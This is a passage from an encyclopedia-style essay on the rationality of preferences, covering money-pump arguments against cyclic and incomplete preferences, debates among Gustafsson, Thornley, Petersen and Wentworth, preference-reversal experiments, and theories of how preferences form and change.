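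Another approach is to let people put off choosing. In a 2006 experiment that Cettolin and Riedl describe, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found that participants postponed choices between gambles and sure sums even when waiting cost them a little. A person with complete preferences might also do this to keep her options open. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues compared people who had to choose between real goods with people who could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than one with a complete ranking. Some of the inconsistency in ordinary choice experiments may therefore come from making people choose between options they have not ranked.

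## Whether rationality requires a complete and transitive ranking

People sometimes choose in cycles and leave options unranked, but this does not show whether doing so is a mistake. The best-known argument that it is a mistake is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave her worse off than when she began. The argument is strong against cycles but weaker against leaving options unranked, where it depends on whether an agent may take her earlier choices into account.

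### Selling Rosa her own job

When Rosa compared her three job offers by counting motives, she preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she has accepted A, and a recruiter who controls all three jobs charges her £20 for each swap:

| Swap | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers C to A | £20 |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | £40 |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | £60 |

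Rosa is back in job A with £60 less, and the recruiter can offer her C again. According to Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, the argument first appeared in a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a professor slips his head of department $25 for each change of post. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story and sets out what the argument assumes. Three of the assumptions matter most:

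- Rosa's preferences hold still during the trades. If she changed her mind between swaps, she could lose money without ever having a cycle.
- Money adds on to any option. If she prefers one job to another, she still prefers it after paying some small fee.
- The past does not bear on her present choice. Once she holds B, she compares it only with what she can still get, and it doesn't matter that she once had A for nothing.

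Gustafsson also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. He holds that whether Rosa is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet, so his argument applies even if dishonest recruiters are very rare.

Gustafsson uses a rule much like Broome's to block a possible objection to the assumption about money, that "A after paying needlessly for it" is a different and worse option than A with £60 less. Jack used the same relabelling to hide his cycle.

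The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the assumption about the past. On his account, a resolute agent chooses a plan and carries it out, even when she would later prefer to do something else. Rosa could resolve to refuse every swap. A strategy is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) accepts that resolute agents can avoid dominated strategies, but questions whether people are psychologically capable of such resolve.

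### Seeing the trades coming

The recruiter's scheme proves little if each offer comes as a surprise, since anyone can lose money to somebody who knows more. If Rosa knows the whole sequence, she can work backwards. She would accept the swap from B to A, so swapping C for B would lead her to A with £60 less. She prefers to keep C, so she would refuse that swap. She therefore pays £20 to swap A for C and stops. She has lost nothing by her own standards, because she prefers C to A even at that price.

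Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer protects her. The recruiter begins by asking for £20 to go away and leave Rosa in job A. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A, also free. Rosa works backwards again:

1. If only the offer of C remained, she would accept it, because she prefers C to A.
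2. Refusing B would therefore lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B.
3. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to B. She prefers A with £20 less to B, so she pays.

She has paid £20 for a job she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the sequence so that an agent pays over $1,000,000 at the start, provided that her preferences remain cyclic when every option comes with slightly more or less money.

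Working backwards often requires an agent to predict what she would do after making an irrational choice, and it is unclear why she should trust herself at that point. Gustafsson's version avoids this problem because Rosa pays at once and the offers end. Suppose she could reach the offer of C without making a mistake. She would then accept C, and she could have foreseen this, so refusing B was a mistake after all. By the same reasoning, refusing to pay is a mistake. Gustafsson needs to assume only that Rosa is rational, and expects to remain so, as long as she has made no mistake.

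Rosa can still avoid losing money if she is willing to act against some of her preferences. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, discusses a rule for choosing from a set of options that form a cycle. Option X "covers" option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything she prefers Y to. A covers A with £20 less, because Rosa prefers A and the two compare with B and C in the same way. If Rosa must never end up with a covered option, she refuses to pay. She then has to go against a preference, either by taking B over A with £20 less or by turning down a later swap that she would like to make. Thoma finds this no stranger than a single choice from all three jobs, where Rosa also has to take one job although she prefers another.

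### From cycles to transitivity

Someone can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. For example, a coffee drinker who cannot taste small differences may be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three to one. Because her strict preferences don't form a cycle, the recruiter's offers would not work on her.

Gustafsson turns her preferences into a cycle by adding small fees. If any fee is enough to break a tie, she prefers one lump free to two lumps for 1p, and two lumps for 1p to three lumps for 2p. But if she cares enough about the taste, she also prefers three lumps for 2p to one lump free. The recruiter can now exploit her as he exploited Rosa.

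This argument for transitivity assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. A person who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but does not rank *x* against *z*, violates transitivity without having a cycle or a tie that a fee could break. Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument against incomplete preferences.

### Trading across a gap

Maya cannot rank the music job against the law job, whether or not the law job pays an extra £500 a year. Suppose she has the better-paid law job and the recruiter offers to swap it for the music job. She accepts, since she doesn't prefer the job she is giving up. He then offers her the law job without the extra £500, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has a worse job than the one she started with. In general terms, she prefers A to A-minus, cannot rank B against either, and trades A for B and then B for A-minus.

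Unlike Rosa's preferences, Maya's permit each trade but do not require it. If she had kept the music job, the recruiter would have gained nothing.

Gustafsson argues that it is still irrational for Maya to accept music. If she makes both trades, she has behaved irrationally overall. She made no mistake in giving up music for ordinary law, because she doesn't prefer music to ordinary law and the better-paid job was no longer available. The mistake must therefore be the trade that took her to music. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person does later, so this trade is a mistake even if she then keeps the music job. Gustafsson concludes that Maya should not give up a sure thing for a choice that could leave her with something worse but not with anything she prefers.

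He then uses her caution against her. Suppose that Maya has the law job, and that the recruiter makes these offers in order, stopping when she accepts one:

1. Keep the law job but pay £100.
2. Keep the law job but pay £200.
3. Take the music job for free.
4. Take the music job and pay £100.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law job and pays nothing. If only offer 4 remained, she might accept or refuse it, because sums this small do not settle the choice between law and music. At offer 3, she would take free music as a precaution, because refusing could leave her with music for £100 and could not bring her anything she prefers to free music. At offer 2, she might pay £200 to keep the law job or refuse and end up with music, because she cannot rank the two outcomes. At offer 1, refusing to pay £100 could therefore lead her to pay £200 for the same job, and could not bring her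 anything she prefers to law less £100. So she pays £100 for a job that she could have kept for nothing, and this time her preferences and her caution require it.

### Never settle for less than one has refused

As a defence, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. When Maya took the music job, she turned down law with the extra £500, so she now refuses law without it and stays in music.

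The rule also protects her from the four offers. She will not pay £200 after refusing to pay £100, nor will she pay for music after refusing it when it was free. Refusing to pay at the start can therefore lead only to free music or to the law job at no cost. She prefers law at no cost to law less £100, and she cannot rank free music against law less £100, so she has no reason to pay.

Maya never has to act against a preference to follow this rule, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. Suppose she has turned down *x*, which she prefers to *y*, and must now choose between *y* and *z*. The rule forbids *y*. Taking *z* would go against a preference only if she preferred *y* to *z*. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer *x* to *z*. Both remaining options would be worse than *x*, so with foresight she would not have turned *x* down.

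This reasoning fails for Rosa's cyclic preferences. Suppose that, in Gustafsson's version of her pump, she refuses to pay £20 and then refuses B. The rule forbids her to take C, because she has turned down B and prefers it to C. She must keep A, although she prefers C to A. In the original pump, the rule can leave her with no permissible choice. Once she has traded A for B, she can either keep B or pay to return to A, and she prefers A without the payment to both.

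Thornley's rule conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that the past is irrelevant to present choices. On his view, once Maya has lost the better-paid law job, it is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to treat ordinary law differently. Her swap to music may look harmless if she is certain that she will follow the rule, but Gustafsson replies that his argument does not depend on what she expects to do. To block his argument, she must claim that breaking the rule later would be irrational.

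People misled by sunk costs usually give up something they now prefer, such as an evening at home, because they have already paid for a ticket. Maya gives up nothing she prefers. If she must choose between options she ranks equally or does not rank at all, it is hard to see why she may toss a coin but not consult her memory.

### Whether there is a theorem

Writers on artificial intelligence have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses from a set of bets, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do not supply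 the missing theorem, because they rest on substantive assumptions such as the irrelevance of the past.

Critics answered that money-pump arguments could supply the missing axioms. An exploiter can charge an agent with cyclic preferences for trading around the cycle, and he can swap options the agent hasn't ranked in whichever direction suits him, since the agent doesn't object. Adding the Complete Class Theorem to these axioms would then give a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the familiar money pump shows only that preferences should not form a cycle, which is a weaker requirement than transitivity, and that his rule prevents the swaps between unranked options.

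Critics also objected that although a rock has no preferences and so cannot end up worse off by them, it is hardly a counterexample to a claim about capable agents. Thornley answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His counterexample is an agent that prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank B against either, and this agent can be as capable as one likes.

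A stronger objection is that Thornley has replaced one assumption with several. His agent doesn't need complete preferences, but it must foresee possible trades, reason backwards and follow a special rule. Thornley accepted this description. His opponents still need to explain why a capable agent would lack foresight or be unable to follow the rule.

### Why committee members might make a deal

John Wentworth first described incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members would benefit from agreeing to fill the gaps. They imagine two members, themselves, who must share a pizza and have these utilities:

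| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that half the time the committee has a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and half the time it has anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If David and John both keep their vetoes, the committee refuses every trade and ends up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. David averages 2 and John 1.5. If each agrees in advance to give up his veto, they still get anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David then averages 2.5 and John 2.

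If one of these situations is more common than the other, a plain agreement could leave one member worse off, so Wentworth and Lorell let the members randomise. If the committee starts with anchovy two-thirds of the time, John can give up his veto completely while David gives up his with probability one half, and anchovy again stays as common as before. In either case the agreement settles how anchovy compares with the other toppings, so the committee acts on a complete ranking from then on.

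Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. Without such triples, any remaining gaps behave like ties, and a single utility function fits. They conclude that an agent with real gaps has an incentive to close them. They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several problems with it. For example, it assumes that the members agree on which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade.

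Thornley's answer addresses this lack of foresight. The committee loses because it vetoes trades one at a time. He proposes that an agent should instead reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It can then choose freely among the remaining sequences. An agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will not refuse anchovy and stay with mushroom, so it benefits from the deal without having to fill the gap in its preferences.

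Wentworth objected that an agent may look ahead without knowing which trades will be on offer. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. In the pizza example, an agent that plans before it knows its starting pizza can see that refusing both trades is worse for both committee members than accepting both. But if it plans to accept both, it will behave the same way as the committee that made the deal.

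### Petersen's result

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of Thornley's defence. Under his rule, an agent considers the plans now acceptable to it and follows any of these that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. The agent can use the earlier comparison to choose between plans, but it never has to choose something it likes less.

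Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen, whether or not it is certain about the future. The agent's preferences don't need to be complete or fully transitive. They only need to be free of cycles that contain a strict preference, even if all the other links are ties.

The rule might still lead an agent to act more and more as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent knows what choices it may face, because it was free to choose any of several plans at the start. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay.

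An agent that discovers new options may lose some of this freedom, because the rule forbids it to choose anything worse than an option it knowingly gave up. Petersen proves that this loss has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as law jobs and music jobs, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but cannot rank options from different groups. However many choices it faces, the agent may always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups.

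Wentworth objected that if an agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, the gaps in its preferences have closed at the start instead of gradually. Petersen replied that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again, which an agent with a strict preference would not do. A complete ranking may predict well enough what the agent does once it has started on a plan, which is what Wentworth wants. But Petersen wants to know which choices the agent regards as acceptable, and a complete ranking gets these wrong.

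Gustafsson shows that Maya can face a certain loss of money if she must ignore her past choices, but Thornley and Petersen show that she can avoid that loss if she may take those choices into account. Wentworth and Lorell give good reason to think that agents who judge each trade separately would do better if the gaps in their preferences were filled. None of this proves that every agent who avoids dominated strategies has complete preferences, or that the gaps in an agent's preferences will remain if someone else can redesign it.

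Gaps in a preference ranking also cause a problem that doesn't involve trades. Suppose two utility functions represent someone's preferences, with law scoring 12 on the first and 0 on the second, music 0 and 12, and teaching 5 and 5. She cannot rank any two of these careers. But a coin toss between law and music averages 6 on both functions, so under the multi-utility rule she prefers the toss to teaching, even though she doesn't prefer either law or music to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that such cases are unavoidable if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes and satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries. It recommends keeping the gaps and giving up independence.

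### Fault or symptom

Even if a money pump works on Rosa, it is unclear what is wrong with her. If the fault were only that she could lose money, she could correct it by avoiding recruiters. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that exploit inconsistent beliefs. He noted that few people offer such bets and that one can refuse to deal with those who do, but that anyone open to exploitation has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

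In 2013 Gustafsson offered a version of the argument that involves no trades. Suppose Rosa has to choose one of her three jobs. Whichever she chooses, she prefers another, so her preferences cannot guide her to a choice she is satisfied with. Maya does not have this problem when she must choose between law and music, because whichever she takes, she does not prefer the other. If the fault in cyclic preferences is that they fail to guide choice in this way, preferences with gaps do not share it.

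Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options need not settle what someone prefers when all of them are available. He uses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome, but prefers mountaineering to home because staying at home would then look cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome. One could redescribe his options to remove the cycle, since he may reasonably care about cowardice. But Levy argues that even someone with a genuine cycle can choose from the whole set without relying on her preferences between pairs. He concludes that neither version of the money pump identifies what is wrong with cycles.

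Davidson, who helped to invent the money pump, later gave a different kind of argument, which compared preference with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third, and anyone who denied this would no longer be talking about length. Similarly, he held that we cannot make clear sense of the claim that someone prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x* all at the same time. On this view, transitivity is part of what "preference" means, so if Rosa seems to have cyclic preferences, we should first suspect that we have misunderstood her.

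This fits Regenwetter and colleagues' account of Tversky's students, but that account does not easily explain the cycles that a minority of participants showed in later experiments. If these people ignored small differences in the chance of winning, it seems natural to say they preferred each gamble to the next, even if they had no overall ranking. Davidson could allow occasional lapses in a person whose preferences mostly make sense. In any case, his argument doesn't support completeness, because a transitive relation can leave pairs unranked. For example, "is an ancestor of" is transitive, but in most pairs of people neither is the other's ancestor.

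In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a cycle of preferences that each seem reasonable to the person who holds them. A man wears a medical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. At the highest setting he would be in agony, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. The self-torturer, as Quinn called him, does not seem confused about any of these comparisons, but acting on them one at a time leaves him worse off than when he started.

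The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* (2023) Thoma discusses, accepts the man's preferences as rational but denies that he must always act on them. The man also judges some settings good and others terrible, although no single step takes him clearly from one category to another. Andreou holds that it is irrational for him to end up in a worse category than he could have reached, so he must stop at some point even though he would prefer to take one more step. Thoma replies that he may not need these categories, because a setting with a little pain and plenty of money covers one with terrible pain, so a rule against covered options already requires him to stop well before the end.

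Thoma then questions whether the self-torturer's preferences deserve such deference. People usually form a preference between options near the end of deliberation, after considering what they like and dislike about each, and they can make mistakes in combining these considerations. Someone might even prefer A with £20 less to A, but paying the £20 would still be foolish. If Thoma is right, what is rational for a person depends on what she cares about, which her preferences may represent badly. The self-torturer cares about pain, but when he compares neighbouring settings he treats an increase too small to feel as no increase. He could detect the increase indirectly, as Gustafsson suggests for cups of coffee, by comparing both settings with a third that feels different from only one of them.

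## How preferences form and change

Money-pump arguments assume that an agent's preferences stay the same while she trades. This is reasonable over an afternoon, but not over a lifetime. A child who wants to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer tax accounting. To describe her with one fixed ranking, we have to explain the change by something other than a new ranking, such as what she has learned since.

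### Derived and fundamental change

Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets. You don't care which you get until you learn that the left-hand ticket has the winning number, and then you want that one. You preferred winning to losing all along. Your preference for the left-hand ticket is derived, because it rests on another preference and a belief. A fundamental preference does not rest on other preferences.

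The standard model of choice under risk handles derived change easily. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to him, applying and being turned down is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. If his chance of getting in is 40%, applying averages 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so he applies. If he learns that his chance is only 30%, the average falls to −1 and he doesn't apply, though his values haven't changed. The average would also fall to −1 if his chance stayed at 40% but he came to dread rejection more, so that it was worth −15 to him. Someone who saw only that Leo hadn't applied couldn't tell whether his beliefs or his values had changed.

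New information can also cause a fundamental change. An outgoing woman might lose her taste for company after reading in a letter that someone she loves has died. The letter gave her no reason to think that parties had become worse, so we can't conclude that a change is derived just because news caused it.

The philosopher Richard Bradley has questioned whether any preference is immune to new information. He argues that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, and that nobody would want wealth if it aroused enough envy to get them killed. One can accept this and still believe in fundamental preferences, as the example of the woman with the letter shows. Most people, when justifying their preferences, stop at something they just like. To deny fundamental preferences altogether, one would have to hold that every preference rests on another. The chain would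 then have to be endless, which is too much for a finite brain, or circular. It would be odd to justify preferring philosophy to finance by a preference for thought over money, and then to justify that by the preference for philosophy.

### The case that tastes never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as the same from year to year and from person to person. They claimed that a model with stable tastes could explain why people buy different things at different times, and that no rival approach was as general or as powerful. To support this, they analysed two of the hardest examples, addiction and fashion.

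In their account, a heroin user wants heroin only as a way to produce euphoria. The more he has used in the past, the more he needs for the same euphoria. Suppose one dose once gave him one unit of euphoria, and he now needs two doses for the same effect. If he is reluctant to give up much euphoria, he might settle for 0.8 units, which takes 1.6 doses. He then takes more heroin than before, although he values euphoria the same as he always did.

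Stigler and Becker explain fashion the same way. People who liked shoulder pads in the 1980s now avoid them, though the jackets haven't changed. Stigler and Becker propose that people want style, meaning a way of standing out socially. A garment provides style only while it is new in a way that others will approve of. Shoulder pads stopped providing it, so people stopped wearing them.

An advantage of this approach is that when behaviour changes, economists have to look for changes in prices, incomes and knowledge, and may discover something by doing so. If they could posit a new taste each time, they could explain any behaviour. A later version of the addiction model makes the testable predictions that people cut back less on addictive goods when a price rise is temporary than when it is permanent, and that people with strong addictions can quit only abruptly.

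However, euphoria and style aren't sold by the unit, so the economist has to assume how much of each people produce from what they buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such production functions are very difficult to determine. Bradley replies to Stigler and Becker that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that the agent ends up with beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of things, which is hard to believe of a human mind. As with unlimited redescription of options, we learn little from a fixed ranking that is compatible with every possible observation.

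Heroin is also an awkward example for the stable-taste view, because it interferes with the brain. If preferences are brain states, years of heroin use would probably change some of the fundamental ones. Growing up and pregnancy plausibly change them too. None of this refutes the stable-taste account of fashion, which at least proposes a hidden good that people recognisably want.

### Preferences that depend on the question

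Stigler and Becker assume that people already have a ranking for economists to discover. In the late 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began to find evidence against this. They noticed that when people put a price on a gamble, the prize mattered most, whereas when they chose between gambles, the chance of winning mattered most. It should therefore be possible to find two gambles such that people choose one and put a higher price on the other. One of their pairs was:

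| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot in several pairs. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the six pairs analysed, students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

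The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

The bets in that experiment were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another with 14 students, a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student made every choice three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the last one, which was binding. After a student named his selling price for a bet, the wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, not the price he had named. Otherwise he played the bet. He therefore could not gain by naming a price above or below what the bet was worth to him, and he could end up worse off. Even so, six students reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet,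 and five did so sometimes.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether these reversals could be mistakes. In their model, each student's true preference is the same in both tasks, but students sometimes report it wrongly, with different error rates for choosing and pricing. No proportion of true preferences for the safe bet fitted the data. The nearest possible value was one half, which would make the two directions of reversal equally common. In the roulette experiment, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%.

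They then interviewed the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter showed them a money pump. He could sell a student the long shot at the student's own price, swap it for the safe bet that the student preferred, buy the safe bet back at the lower price the student had put on it, and start again. Two refused to change anything. One student said that he used two different models for choosing and pricing, that neither was really accurate, and that he wouldn't change them.

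### What causes the reversals

A preference reversal looks like one of Rosa's cycles. A student prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but says the long shot is worth $6 to him and the safe bet $4. He also prefers $6 to $4. If he is really indifferent between each bet and the price he gives it, his preferences form a cycle.

A person may not be indifferent between a bet and the price he puts on it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude in *The causes of preference reversal* that intransitivity does not adequately explain why people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. They attribute the reversal mainly to the fact that different ways of asking produce different preferences, and in particular that people overprice long shots. They argue that prizes count for more in pricing than in choosing because prizes and prices are both amounts of money.

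Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone who has to name a price for a bet starts from the prize and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A $4 prize with a 99% chance needs hardly any adjustment, whereas a $16 prize with a 33% chance needs a great deal. In their first experiment, students asked an average of $3.56 more for the long shots than the bets' expected value. In another experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected only how students priced the bets, while the relative size of the possible losses affected only which bets they chose.

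Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Economists had reason to hope that the pattern was an artefact of the laboratory, and David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate it in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted through all their changes to the method. Grether and Plott also found that real incentives made the effect stronger, though later work casts doubt on the measure they used.

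Practice reduces preference reversals more than financial incentives do. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied choices and prices inside and outside markets, with repetition and feedback, and Collins and James credit Grether and Cox with reducing the number of reversals. In another experiment, where people sold gambles in repeated auctions, their opening prices led to the usual reversals, but the reversals involved much less money by the final round. Some experiments with repetition have also found reversals in both directions about equally often, as careless mistakes would produce. Participants may have gradually discovered a ranking they already had, but the market could equally have taught them one.

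### Constructed preferences

Reversals are not limited to gambles. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a 1999 experiment with two job offers:

- Job A pays $31,500 and has 15 days of holiday.
- Job B pays $36,500 and has 5 days of holiday.

Most students chose B. Later they saw A again, next to a job with 5 days of holiday and no stated salary, and had to fill in the salary that would make the two jobs equally good. Most wrote more than $36,500. By that answer, B pays too little to be as good as A, so they should have chosen A.

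Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. On this view, the student's general attitudes to money and free time were too vague to settle the comparison between the jobs, and the task determined how she made them precise. Neither of her answers, then, is a true preference that the other distorts. Rosa was in a similar position if, as Nozick thought, she assigned weights to her motives only while deciding.

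The evidence supports the view that people construct preferences in close decisions, where each option has something in its favour, but this view should not be extended to every preference. Nobody has to construct a preference for $16 over $4, and a student offered job B with 15 days of holiday would surely choose it over A however the question was asked.

Decision theorists usually require that all of a person's preferences fit together, across every decision she might face. Kim objects that she would then need preferences over complete descriptions of how the world might turn out, and no human can grasp even one of these. He compares this to asking people to rank dog alarms, which are too high-pitched for humans to hear, by how startling they sound. It would make no sense to insist that those rankings be transitive. Kim proposes that we require coherence only within a single decision and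 treat wider coherence as a matter of degree. He would also ask whether people constructed their preferences well, which is a large addition to the instrumental model.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are unripe and fit only for louts. Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they shift towards what the agent can get. A person's preferences adapt in the same way when he is turned down for a job and decides that he never wanted it.

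Adaptive preferences are a particular problem for economists, who would say Nora went to the cinema because the trains were cancelled. That explanation assumes her ranking of the options is fixed, so it fails if she starts to think less of hiking because the trains aren't running.

People's preferences can also drift the other way, so that they want what they can't have. Elster's example is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and in London when he is in Paris. Mongin points out that this example is a different phenomenon, because the man can leave either city whenever he likes. His preferences depend on where he is, not on what is available to him.

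Elster distinguishes the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He suggests that the fox's kind of change typically makes people think less of what they can't have, and tends to go too far, whereas deliberate training makes them think more of what they can have. This is plausible, but Mongin notes that utility theory has trouble expressing it. Suppose the fox used to prefer grapes to blackberries and now prefers blackberries. The new ranking is the same whether grapes went down or blackberries went up, and since utility has no natural zero, utility numbers can't show which happened either. Elster's claim about overshooting is also hard to test because the two processes often mix. A soldier may ask to go to the front to become braver, and then become indifferent to danger without intending to.

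Even when a person's preferences have clearly changed, it may be unclear what the change means. A farmer who once worked in the city goes back to the land because he misses it. He may be acting out of habit, or he may be the only person in the village who knows both lives well enough to compare them.

### Institutions and tastes

In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and tastes as well as distributing goods. These institutions affect how people see a situation, for example as a sale or a favour. Paying people for a task can weaken their willingness to do it for its own sake. Institutions also influence whom people deal with and how often, which affects whether habits such as trust or hard bargaining serve them well enough to spread.

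People can change their behaviour in response to an incentive without changing their preferences. If a warehouse switches from an hourly wage to paying by the parcel and its workers stop helping one another, they may only be responding to the pay. We have evidence that their preferences changed if they still don't help one another after the warehouse goes back to the hourly wage. Even then, an economist in the tradition of Stigler and Becker would try to explain the behaviour by what the workers had learned about their colleagues, rather than by a change in preferences.

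Bowles's view makes it harder to judge institutions by how well they satisfy people's preferences, because people might have had other preferences under other institutions. Elster discusses the Industrial Revolution in these terms, supposing that industry made people better off but also made them think less of their society, because they now knew that a fairer industrial one was possible. Whether or not this left them worse off, Elster suggests that they had at least become more autonomous, since, unlike the fox, they now wanted something better than the best they could get. Mongin objects that the comparison requires people before industrialisation to have had preferences about a society they could hardly have imagined. He adds that the example conflicts with another test of autonomy that Elster tentatively proposes.

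### How stable preferences are

Researchers have measured the same people's attitudes to risk and delay more than once. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), offered around 1,400 Americans choices between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, over two years. As a group, participants were as patient at the end as at the beginning. Individuals' answers were also fairly consistent by the standards of such studies. Some people's answers did change, but the researchers found no link between these changes and changes in circumstances shown in tax records.

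How stable risk preferences appear depends on how researchers measure them. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some of the participants after six months. People's descriptions of their own attitudes and habits were much more stable than their behaviour in gambling tasks. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter studied villagers in Paraguay over several years and found little stability in experimental measures of risk and time preferences.

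We shouldn't conclude that the villagers' tastes kept changing, because a noisy measure gives different results on different days even if the underlying preference is fixed. A stable self-description doesn't prove that tastes are fixed either, because a person may keep calling herself cautious out of habit. The safest reading is that most people have broad, lasting tendencies towards caution or patience, but that these only partly determine any particular choice.

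### Adjusting the rest of a ranking

A person who changes one preference may have to change others to stay consistent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that she should change as little as possible, measured by how many of her pairwise preferences differ before and after. Suppose she ranks science fiction above crime and crime above fantasy. If she comes to prefer fantasy to crime, she only needs to swap those two. But if she comes to prefer fantasy to science fiction, she can either move fantasy to the top or move science fiction to the bottom, and each alters two pairs. Hansson therefore lets an experience "loosen" some options, which then move first. If rereading *The Lord of the Rings* has loosened her view of fantasy, fantasy goes to the top. Till Grüne-Yanoff, who developed the approach with Hansson, defends keeping changes small partly by arguing that considered preferences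 take effort to form and that people rely on them when making long-term plans.

Bradley's method, generalised conditioning, works with degrees of belief and desire. When a person changes her attitude to one matter, she keeps her attitudes *conditional* on that matter and works out the rest from them. Suppose Leo has two job offers, one with a 90% chance of being by the sea and the other with a 10% chance. At first he doesn't care where he lives, and each job adds 4 to the desirability of living in either place, so he is indifferent between them. Then he falls in love with the sea, and the desirability of living there rises to 3 while that of living inland falls to −3. Each job still adds 4 in either place, so the first is now worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 and the second 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. Grüne-Yanoff objects that this method does not guarantee the smallest possible change, since Bradley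 has no measure of how similar two sets of desires are.

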